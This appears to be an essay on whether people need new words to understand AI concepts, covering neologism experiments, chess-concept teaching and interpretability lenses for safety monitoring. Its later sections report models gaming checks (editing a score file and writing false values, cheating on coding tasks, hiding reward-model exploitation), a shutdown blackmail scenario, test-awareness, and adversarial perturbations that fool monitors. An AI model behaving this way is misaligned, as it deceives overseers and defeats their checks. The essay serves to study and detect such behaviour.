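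Another difficulty comes from the philosopher Sean Kelly's example of a wall partly in sunlight, which looks the same colour throughout even though its sunny and shaded parts look different. "That colour" applies to both parts, so it doesn't capture the difference. Peacocke answers that concepts of lighting can capture it. In a model, a probe for the wall's colour should likewise give the same result for both parts. A researcher would have to realise that the lighting differed, then use a second probe to detect it.

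### The argument for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people need to invent words in order to understand AI. Their argument has roughly four premises:

1. People and machines divide the world into different concepts.
2. To understand or control a machine, people have to communicate these concepts in both directions.
3. Communication works best with short expressions that people can reuse and combine.
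4. Existing words are often unsuitable, because a familiar word suggests a familiar concept and an accurate description may be very long.

The first premise is assumed rather than proved. One objection is that larger models will come to share our concepts. The reply is that systems with superhuman abilities are likely to widen the gap between their concepts and ours, and that models still react to changes in a prompt that look meaningless to people.

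For the last premise, they cite OpenAI's "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Calling it "sentiment" encourages people to assume it matches the human concept, while a new name would remind them that it probably differs in ways nobody has examined. This is a good reason to be careful with labels, but a subscript or a number would work as well as a new word.

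The most serious objection is that existing language is sufficient. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that ordinary words may be able to describe any concept, at length. They compare this to describing a house every time instead of saying "house", which would also rule out compounds like "houseboat". Their case for new words is therefore about efficiency, which is a weaker claim than their title suggests. People usually fill such gaps by combining existing words and giving the phrase a new meaning, as with "prompt injection".

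They also don't want a word for every feature. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would be too specific to reuse, and "thing" is too general to convey much. A useful new word also has to refer to something a learner is nearly ready to understand.

#### The length and diversity experiments

To test the idea, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim added a word to a Gemma model. They gave the word a new row in the embedding matrix and trained only that row, on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The model therefore behaves exactly as before on prompts that don't contain the word.

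When requests for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words used the ordinary word "ensure", Gemma never met the length requirement on the test questions. It met the requirement much more often when a new word replaced "ensure".

Another word stood for variety. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a series of different answers to each question, seeing its earlier ones each time. The training preferred each new answer over the previous one. The researchers then asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, over and over. If the guesses were random, the chance of having named the right number after n guesses would be

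1 − (8/9)ⁿ

which is 69 percent after 10 guesses and over 99 percent after 40. Gemma mostly said 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses its chance was only about 20 percent. Adding the new word raised it substantially.

These experiments show that a trained vector can control a model better than the English word does, but not that people lacked the vocabulary, since English already has common words for the concepts involved, "length" and "variety".

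A third experiment went in the other direction, from machine to human. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained a new word for "good" on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. When asked for an "extremely good" answer using this word, Gemma gave answers that it later scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good". An "extremely good" tiramisu recipe was effusive, while the opposite request produced a refusal. Readers can learn something about Gemma's preferences from these example answers, but not from the word itself.

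### Asking a model what a new word means

In the follow-up, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked the model to explain such words. They taught Gemma 3 4B seven words, using requests such as "Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" stands for the new token. The training contained no definitions. They then collected the model's replies to 12 questions about each word, had Gemini condense them into one description, and put the description into the prompt in place of the word. They call this plug-in evaluation. They also tried single words that Gemma gave as synonyms. The score is

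gap closed = (result − normal behaviour) / (training examples − normal behaviour)

so 0 percent means no change and 100 percent means that the answers match the training examples.

| Trained behaviour | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
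| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions work surprisingly well for a model that has only seen the word in requests. Gemma, for example, described its "wrong" answers as "like a digital shrug". But a description can produce the right score without giving the right meaning. The one for wrong answers asks for random words, strings of characters and misspellings. This makes answers wrong and closes more than the whole gap, but the same description would fit any garbled text.

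Gemini may also have described how Gemma wrote its answers instead of what it reported in them. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues suspect this happened with "like", since Gemma used the word more often while answering the 12 questions. The same could have happened with the short answers.

Some synonyms worked on models but would puzzle a person. The researchers call these machine-only synonyms. In an early experiment with a word for one-sentence answers, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4.

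A simpler possibility is that many of the synonyms partly reflect where each vector started. Each new word began as a copy of an unrelated English word, "accurate" for the three length-related behaviours and "single" for the others. The synonyms for the short-answer word ("exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical") and some of those for the flattery word ("unique" and "unrivaled") are close to these starting words. Researchers could check this by training the same behaviour from several starting words and seeing which synonyms recur.

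Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method on Mistral 7B. A word for child-friendly answers closed 69 percent of the gap, and the model gave "childlike" and "simple" as synonyms. Its answers were more technical with "not ~kidmode" and still more technical with "anti-~kidmode". Yet when the researchers asked what the word meant, the model sometimes invented terms such as "mutexpoitary". They suspect that these were attempts at the new token, which the model had never learned to produce. Combining the word with one for short answers reduced its effect to 23 percent, so new words don't always combine as easily as ordinary ones.

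### Explaining a feature or only labelling it

An explanation of a feature lets people predict where it will appear or what it will do, whereas a label only lets them refer to it. The new words in these experiments are labels for trained vectors, and any explanation comes from the accompanying descriptions.

Those descriptions are in ordinary English, so when they work, they suggest that the existing vocabulary was sufficient. All seven behaviours could already be named, including those whose descriptions fail, such as "like", which is easy to state as using the word "like" a lot.

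A better test used a new word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. English has no word for that property, and people couldn't judge it by reading. Using the new word worked 67 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for showing Gemma five examples in the prompt. Part of the success came from brevity, since 63 percent of the answers also counted as short. The result is evidence that a word can control an unnamed property, but it doesn't show that anyone came to understand the property.

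A model can learn to produce a behaviour when prompted with a new word, yet be unable to use that word to recognise the behaviour. This depends partly on how the word was trained. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained words for unwanted behaviours such as reckless advice. In pilot tests, they asked two small Qwen models whether an answer showed the behaviour and which of two answers showed more of it. Words trained only through requests like "Give me a ~reckless answer" failed in 11 of 12 tests, while words trained on questions about the behaviour passed in 17 of 18 runs.

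*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar test of human understanding, in which a person learns about a machine's concept and then has to predict which new cases the machine would count as examples. "Lack" shortens answers in two models, but it is a poor name for people because someone who knew only that word wouldn't predict one-sentence answers. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of this work, says that nobody has yet characterised the conditions under which good explanations appear, and asks whether they are less likely for concepts that are less tied to particular words.

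### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts a stricter standard that the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed in 1988. A weak machine learner improves with data, and a strong one also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong one teaches people so that they can use the knowledge themselves. Meeting the ultra-strong standard doesn't require a name for what was learned, and researchers have tried to meet it in chess.

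AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts behind its plans without using any human labels. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it considered and rejected, and recorded the network's states z⁺ and z⁻ along each. Then they searched for a vector v that solves

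minimise Σ|vᵢ| such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

The constraint makes the concept at least as strong in the chosen line as in the rejected ones. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Minimising the sum keeps most entries of v at zero, so the concept is as simple as possible.

The researchers tested whether each vector could be used to teach an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves. They trained it on example positions and tested it on new ones, and 97.6 percent of the vectors failed. They then removed 27.1 percent of the rest, keeping only vectors that they could rebuild more accurately from the states in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. Passing this second filter is reasonable evidence that a concept is rare in human play, but it doesn't prove that no player has ever thought of it.

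Four top grandmasters then took part in a three-stage study. They first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's intended line of play for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody gave the players names or definitions for the concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 percent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42, and 38 to 44. Three players had 12 puzzles per stage and the fourth had 16, so together they solved about 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's play and 24 of 52 afterward.

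The improvement is encouraging but not conclusive. The fourth player improved by only one puzzle, and the final puzzles may have been easier than the first ones. The study also had no comparison group that practised on unrelated AlphaZero positions, so the players may have learned to expect AlphaZero's style in general. The researchers did make this comparison with the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned a concept faster from examples of that concept than from random positions. This supports the idea that the examples teach something specific, though people may learn differently.

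Results varied by concept. On a concept that combined placing one's own pieces better with restricting the opponent's, a grandmaster missed all four plans at first and found two of four afterwards. On another, which involved playing for space while behind in material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in the example from the first stage but rejected AlphaZero's move in the example from the last stage.

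The concepts could also be described. One player explained that a bishop move was clever because it provoked a pawn advance that White could later exploit. Players have words for every part of such a plan, but they lacked a single idea of when the parts belong together. Examples seem to have taught them some of it. Go may be a second case. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study showing that human players have improved since AlphaGo by moving away from traditional strategies.

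### What probes, examples and dictionaries can identify

You can train a linear probe for a feature without naming it, as long as you have examples sorted into two groups. The chess study shows that a machine's own choices can be used to sort them. But the probe learns whatever separates the two groups, which may not be the intended feature.

A person can learn the feature from a set of examples, as the grandmasters did, but any set fits more than one concept. Africa and Holmes ran into this with a word for harassment. They paired each toxic reply with a civil version written by another model, so the two differed in general style as well as toxicity. The model had trouble producing the resulting word for toxic replies, and the researchers suspect that it never learned to separate the two differences. Near misses help. To teach a shade, for example, showing neighbouring shades that don't count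 is more useful than showing more objects in the right shade.

A learned dictionary, such as a sparse autoencoder, finds candidate features without any labels. Each feature has a number, such as 948 in π0.5's action expert, and a researcher can measure and change the feature without knowing what to call it. *Position* (2025) recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts. However, it defines concepts through natural-language descriptions, so features that nobody can describe would remain unidentified.

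A feature may also be hard to name because it doesn't correspond to any one concept. *DECODE* (2026) describes pairs of features that divide a topic between them with no discernible principle, such as two that respond to different mathematical terms. A feature's number isn't a permanent name either, because retraining the dictionary can produce a different set of features.

It is also common for a feature to have an accurate name that doesn't identify it. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined the labels that experts had written for 722 features from two language models. There were only 235 different labels, and 82 percent of the features shared theirs with at least one other. "Plural nouns" applied to 101 features. Identifying one feature among 722 takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits, and the labels provided an average of 6.65. The remaining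 2.85 bits correspond to a choice among about seven features.

Some of these features are in different models or layers, so adding the location to the label would separate them. Location wouldn't be enough for 46 of the 106 labels that the experts used more than once, because those labels applied to features in a single layer. The experts' notes contain some of the missing detail, for instance that one "plural nouns" feature responds mainly in scientific contexts.

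McCann proposes a test that takes this into account. For a feature f and a similar feature g, a judge reads the description of f and two texts, one that activates only f and one that activates only g, and picks the text that fits the description better. A description that separates the two features perfectly scores 1, and one that fits both equally well scores about 0.5, however accurate it is. McCann hasn't yet run the test. It could also be used with image patches, where "cat's ear" might describe two features correctly and still score about 0.5 if one responds to ears that tilt left and the other to ears that tilt right.

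## Can the features that matter for safety be named?

Nobody needs a name for every feature in a model. A company that monitors its models for danger only has to recognise the features that could lead to harm, such as an intention to deceive. But a short argument suggests that word readouts can't be enough even for this:

1. A word readout returns only what its description set can express.
2. Models use features that the description set can't express.
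3. Some of those features matter for safety.
4. Therefore, a monitor that relies only on word readouts will miss features that matter for safety.

### Description sets can grow

Premise 1 is true by definition, but researchers can choose a larger description set. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes one attempt, the "oracle lens". One model proposes short phrases for a state, and a second model converts each phrase into a vector. Training rewards the first model when a weighted sum of those vectors comes close to the state. In the scenario where the Jacobian lens could show only "black" for blackmail, the oracle lens returned "blackmail him by revealing" and "personal leverage over him". On average, its phrases explained 31 percent of the variation in the states, after a rescaling that evens out the dimensions.

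The tokenizer also affects what a lens can name. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) applied the Jacobian lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary contains many Chinese phrases as single entries. When the model read ambiguous sentences, the lens showed several entries with meanings such as "what does it mean". An English vocabulary would have split the same idea into several tokens. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the model normally explained the pun, but when Nanda and two colleagues pushed its states away from those entries, it listed the health benefits of eggs instead. These results are preliminary, and the examples were hand-picked.

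Two earlier examples support premise 2: feature 948 affects how high a robot lifts a bowl, and Qwen3-VL-2B learned to match squiggles that had no names. But many features that a readout misses do have names, such as the result of a count. A safer version of the premise is that models use features that the readout doesn't return. A monitor that relies on the readout misses these features whether the word is missing from the vocabulary or only from the readout's list.

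Premise 3 is more controversial, because the features that a readout misses might be mostly harmless.

### The case that dangerous features have names

To deceive someone, a model may have to work out what the person believes, what to hide and what to say instead. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence that such unspoken reasoning depends on a small, nameable part of the model's states, which they call the J-space.

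The J-space contains every vector that a short weighted sum of the Jacobian lens's vectors, one for each vocabulary entry, can produce:

c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with every c ≥ 0 and k usually at most 25

A state's J-space part is the point in the J-space nearest to that state, and the rest of the state is the difference between the two. Without the limit on k, the J-space would include almost every state. In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variation in the states.

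To find out what this small part does, the researchers exchanged concepts inside the model. In one example, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. It said "soccer". If the state contains an amount c_s of the lens vector for "soccer", v_s, and an amount c_r of the vector for "rugby", v_r, the swap is

h′ = h + (c_s − c_r)(v_r − v_s)

This exchanges the two amounts and leaves the rest of the state alone. The model then said "rugby".

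They also needed concept representations that didn't come from the lens. They took the model's state just before it responded to a request such as "Tell me about rugby", subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and split the result into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part typically made up 6 to 7 percent of the variance. They then swapped each part separately.

A similar experiment used 90 questions with an unspoken middle step, such as identifying China before answering a question about it. In the table, a swap succeeds in the naming test if the new item is among the model's top five outputs, and in the reasoning test if the answer that fits the new middle step ranks first.

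| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Unspoken reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The naming results partly follow from the method, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output. The researchers also gave all the changes in the naming test the same length. The J-space part was naturally about a quarter as long as the remainder (√(0.065/0.935) ≈ 0.26), so equalizing the lengths gave the J-space part roughly four times its usual relative weight. The reasoning test is more informative because the model never outputs the middle step. Holding the J-space values fixed removed most of the remainder's effect, which suggests that the remainder works largely by changing the J-space in later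 layers.

Features outside the J-space also look mostly harmless. Gurnee and colleagues examined features from a sparse autoencoder and found that at most about 15 percent were closely aligned with the J-space, not counting features that simply trigger the next word. The others mainly tracked syntax and layout details that a safety monitor could ignore with little loss, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

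Some readouts also name things that the input doesn't put into words. The Jacobian lens returned words for a protein's biological function when the input was the protein's amino acid sequence, written as letters. It also returned words showing that the model had recognised a face when the input was a face drawn in keyboard characters. Both inputs were text, so these results don't show that the lens would work as well on a photograph.

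### What the audits found

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for unstated assessments in safety tests. When Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results, words such as "fake" and "injection" appeared in the lens, although the model's answer ignored the results. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system but edited a score file instead, and the lens returned "manipulation" while the model wrote the false values.

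They then examined two models that other researchers had trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The lens often returned "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the model's answers to 40 ordinary coding requests, but almost never returned these words for a normally trained model.

The other model had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words for this model even when the request was unrelated, but never for the comparison model. The logit lens showed neither word for the misbehaving model.

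No single vocabulary entry means "secretly pleasing a biased reward model", but two ordinary words revealed the objective. The argument's conclusion therefore requires a further assumption, that no nameable feature reliably accompanies the nameless one. If one does, monitoring it can detect the danger without describing it completely.

Nanda considers the "reward" and "bias" result impressive but doubts how far it generalises. Training a model on one narrow subject may make it represent that subject all the time, so an objective that arises in ordinary training could be harder to see.

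Some evidence also suggests that nameable features affect honesty. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work and asked for them. They then tested it without interruptions. In one set of tests, the model had to summarise work in which an agent had faked a software bug. Training reduced the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Erasing the lens directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised it to 0.22.

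In a second set of tests, with hidden instructions to deceive users, training reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.05. Erasing the directions for 63 such words raised it only to 0.23, so some of the improvement probably depended on features that those words don't cover.

### Behaviour that bypasses the J-space

The same researchers provide the best evidence for premise 3. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of a regular length. When it continued a passage, it broke the lines at about the right column, but no numbers appeared among the lens's top three words. Swapping the lens values of numbers in the forties with those of numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When they asked the model for the line length instead, numbers appeared in the readout, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model can therefore use the same information with or without the J-space, depending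 on the task.

In a similar test with Spanish passages, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever the task. When the researchers asked the model for a famous author in the passage's language, replacing the "Spanish" representation with "French" changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish after the same replacement, so it used that representation only to answer the author question.

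The researchers also erased the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. When they did this across a wide range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell almost to zero. The erasure had almost no effect on multiple-choice questions or on judging whether a text was positive or negative.

A harmful habit might bypass the J-space in the same way. For example, a coding model that has inserted the same security flaw thousands of times might no longer need to represent "secretly" to do it. Gurnee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't find such a case. Further training on coding tasks made the suspicious words more frequent in the model that learned to cheat, so practice doesn't always hide a behaviour from the lens.

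False alarms are another problem. In the blackmail scenario, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The lens returned "leverage", "threatening" and "murder" before the model responded, but the model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The words may show that the model recognised an opportunity or a danger, without showing what it intended to do.

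A monitor also has to read many positions, because when the model represented a concept while doing arithmetic internally, the concept and the answer rarely appeared at the same token. The lens usually fails in the early layers, and some readouts from later layers make no sense either. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient, or that every sophisticated plan must appear there.

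### What outside reviewers thought

Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was one of the outside experts Anthropic invited to comment on the paper. Nanda is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a shared "cognitive space" and that the Jacobian lens gives partial access to it, but expects the lens to miss important things and produce many false positives. Nanda considers it more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

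Nanda and colleagues reproduced the results for multilingual prompts and misspellings on Qwen 3.6 27B, but not those for poetry and arithmetic, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because the model was weaker. On factual questions with a middle step, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the middle step, so this test didn't provide clear evidence of a separate hidden step in Qwen.

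The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop global workspace theory, which holds that the brain shares a small amount of information among many specialised processes. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, written with colleagues, they propose gradually increasing a picture's contrast and checking whether the J-space representation appears suddenly while the states in earlier layers change smoothly.

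Gurnee and colleagues tried something similar with text, mixing the embeddings of two country names in different proportions. The early layers reflected the mixture, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, the states mostly settled on one country or the other. If images behave the same way, a word readout might miss a faint signal that the early layers contain.

In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study whether AI could be conscious, agree that some representations are especially accessible to the model, but doubt that these correspond exactly to vocabulary entries. For example, a model might have separate representations for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on. If so, some of the model's deliberate reasoning could lie outside the J-space, though researchers might eventually be able to name it with a better set of descriptions.

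Gurnee and colleagues also compared the Jacobian lens with natural language autoencoders as tools for an AI investigator, which had to judge 18 claims about what Claude Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts. The investigator did about as well with the lens as with the autoencoders on four transcripts, but clearly worse on the other two.

One of the two was the Russian reply to an English prompt, described earlier. Unlike the autoencoder's descriptions, the lens returned no Russian-related words before "vodka" appeared. The disagreement doesn't show which method was wrong, because the benchmark's correct answers also came from the autoencoders' descriptions.

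Barez and colleagues write in their survey of interpretability that it is unclear whether current methods are sufficient for the most serious failures that behavioural tests handle poorly.

### Almost no evidence from images, sound or action

Gurnee and colleagues ran their J-space experiments only on text. The forum experiment that swapped "dog" and "cat" in LLaVA-1.5 was similar, but it didn't compare the J-space part of a concept with the rest. In Banayeeanzade and colleagues' comparison, the Jacobian lens found the right word for 13 to 48 percent of the visual cases, depending on the model. Neither the swap experiment nor this comparison shows how much of a model's reasoning about an image passes through nameable features.

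Gurnee and colleagues also give a reason to expect differences. They suggest that the J-space may be tied to words because a language model produces only words, and they predict that a model able to generate images could develop a visual counterpart. By the same logic, a model that controls a robot might use movements and spatial layouts in its internal planning. The case against premise 3 is therefore weakest for models like π0.5, whose action expert never produces words.

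### Four things a monitor might look for

A monitor can work without a name for the feature it tracks if it has a labelled signal, meaning a number someone has checked against known cases. The number could come from a sensor, a linear probe or the score of a single word. Names matter more when nobody yet knows what to look for, or when a person has to understand an alarm.

#### Suspicion of being tested

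A model may behave better when it treats a situation as a likely test than it would in real use. English has many words for such a situation, and the Jacobian lens often returns them. In the blackmail scenario, it returned "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When Gurnee and colleagues erased the directions for 28 related words and word fragments, the share of runs in which Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 percent. The number of runs in which it attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180.

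Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, suggests that the model's original good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. Nanda considers the experiment confounded, because erasing these directions also makes the model less likely to write that it is in a test, and what it writes influences what it does next.

Nanda still expects some real effect, because the original model didn't attempt blackmail even when it failed to mention a test. It failed to mention one in about 52 runs. If the blackmail rate in those runs had been 13 in 180, the probability of seeing no attempts would have been

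(1 − 13/180)⁵² ≈ 0.02

This supports Nanda's point, although the runs came from only six prompts and weren't fully independent. Even with the directions erased, the model refused to attempt blackmail in 93 percent of runs, often on ethical grounds.

Gurnee and colleagues also turned the readout into a single score:

s = mean log p("fictional", "simulation") − mean log p(100 unrelated words)

They compared the score with the output of a system based on natural language autoencoders, which had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in Opus 4.6 transcripts. The score separated flagged from unflagged positions with an AUC of 0.85. At that AUC, a threshold that catches 80 percent of the flagged positions could also catch roughly 25 percent of the others, producing about 158 correct alarms and 23,450 false ones. Some of the false alarms could be positions that the autoencoders wrongly left unflagged,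 but the score is too imprecise to use alone.

A labelled signal could be enough for an alarm, but labels are hard to obtain because nobody can directly observe an unspoken suspicion. The words returned by the Jacobian lens are therefore especially useful. One sparse-autoencoder feature responded to passages about neutron capture and the expansion of the universe, so a researcher might have labelled it "technical writing", but the lens returned "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The model identified the blackmail scenario as a test in 28 of 50 runs, and in 10 of 50 when the feature was suppressed.

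#### Distress in a voice

Distress also has a name, and the Jacobian lens can find related words when a model reads text. Gurnee and colleagues tested nine messages in which a user mentioned a recent death while asking for practical help. Words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked at or near the top of the lens's output while Sonnet 4.5 was still reading the message. But these users had stated their loss in words, and a caller who sounds distressed may not.

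The evidence from speech models is less encouraging. Hsu and colleagues' probe detected emotions that the vocabulary entries rarely named, and Qwen2-Audio often failed to name a speaking style that a probe could identify. Neither study used the Jacobian lens, so a better readout might still find a word such as "upset".

A monitor for distress on a telephone helpline doesn't need the word "distress" to appear in the readout, or even to be in the model's vocabulary. If people who share an understanding of "distress" label recordings, a probe trained on them can return a score that rises with the level of distress. The harder problem is whether the probe works for new speakers and languages, and for callers whose distress sounds different from that in the recordings.

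#### Grip force near a limit

A description needs a number, a unit and the limit to show how close a robot's grip is to the 40 newtons that would break the glass. We have little reason to expect a word readout to provide them. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped number words inside Sonnet 4.5, the answer changed as intended in none of 48 trials, compared with 42 of 48 when they swapped countries. The model may process small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that don't match the number words.

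For this monitor, measuring the force matters more than naming it, and a force sensor can measure it. Without a sensor, the model's state may not contain the force at all. If the model receives force readings, a probe might predict the force the model is about to apply. Suppose the probe's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 newtons. An alarm that goes off at a predicted force of 36 newtons would then miss about 2 percent of the cases in which the force is about to reach 40.

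If a readout reliably returned "glass" or "fragile" at the object's image patches, the system could still use those words to lower the maximum force before the gripper closed.

#### An image change that people can't see

An attacker can change a model's answer by altering a picture's pixels too slightly for people to notice, because many tiny changes can add up. In Gemma 4 12B, each number in a patch's input vector begins as a weighted sum of 6,912 colour values. Suppose all the weights are the same size and every colour value changes by the same small amount. Random increases and decreases would mostly cancel out, but if the attacker chooses them all to push the sum the same way, the total change is √6,912 ≈ 83 times the typical random change.

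Specialists call this an adversarial perturbation. The name covers the general type of attack, but a person can't tell by looking whether it applies to a new picture, and the individual patterns usually have no names. This makes adversarial perturbations a strong example for premise 3.

A word readout is more likely to show the effect of the attack than the perturbation that caused it. If the perturbation makes the model represent a cat as a dog, the readout may return "dog" at the cat's patches. That would match the model's wrong answer, so only someone who compared the words with the picture would notice the error. The perturbation may be easiest to detect in the early layers, since Ogata and Nakashima found that fine image detail has much more influence there, but those are also the layers where the Jacobian lens works worst on text.

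A labelled signal is more promising because researchers can make altered copies of ordinary pictures and train a probe to distinguish them from the originals. The probe doesn't need a name for each pattern. But it may learn to detect only the attacks in its training data, and an attacker with access to the probe can search for a change that misleads both the probe and the model.
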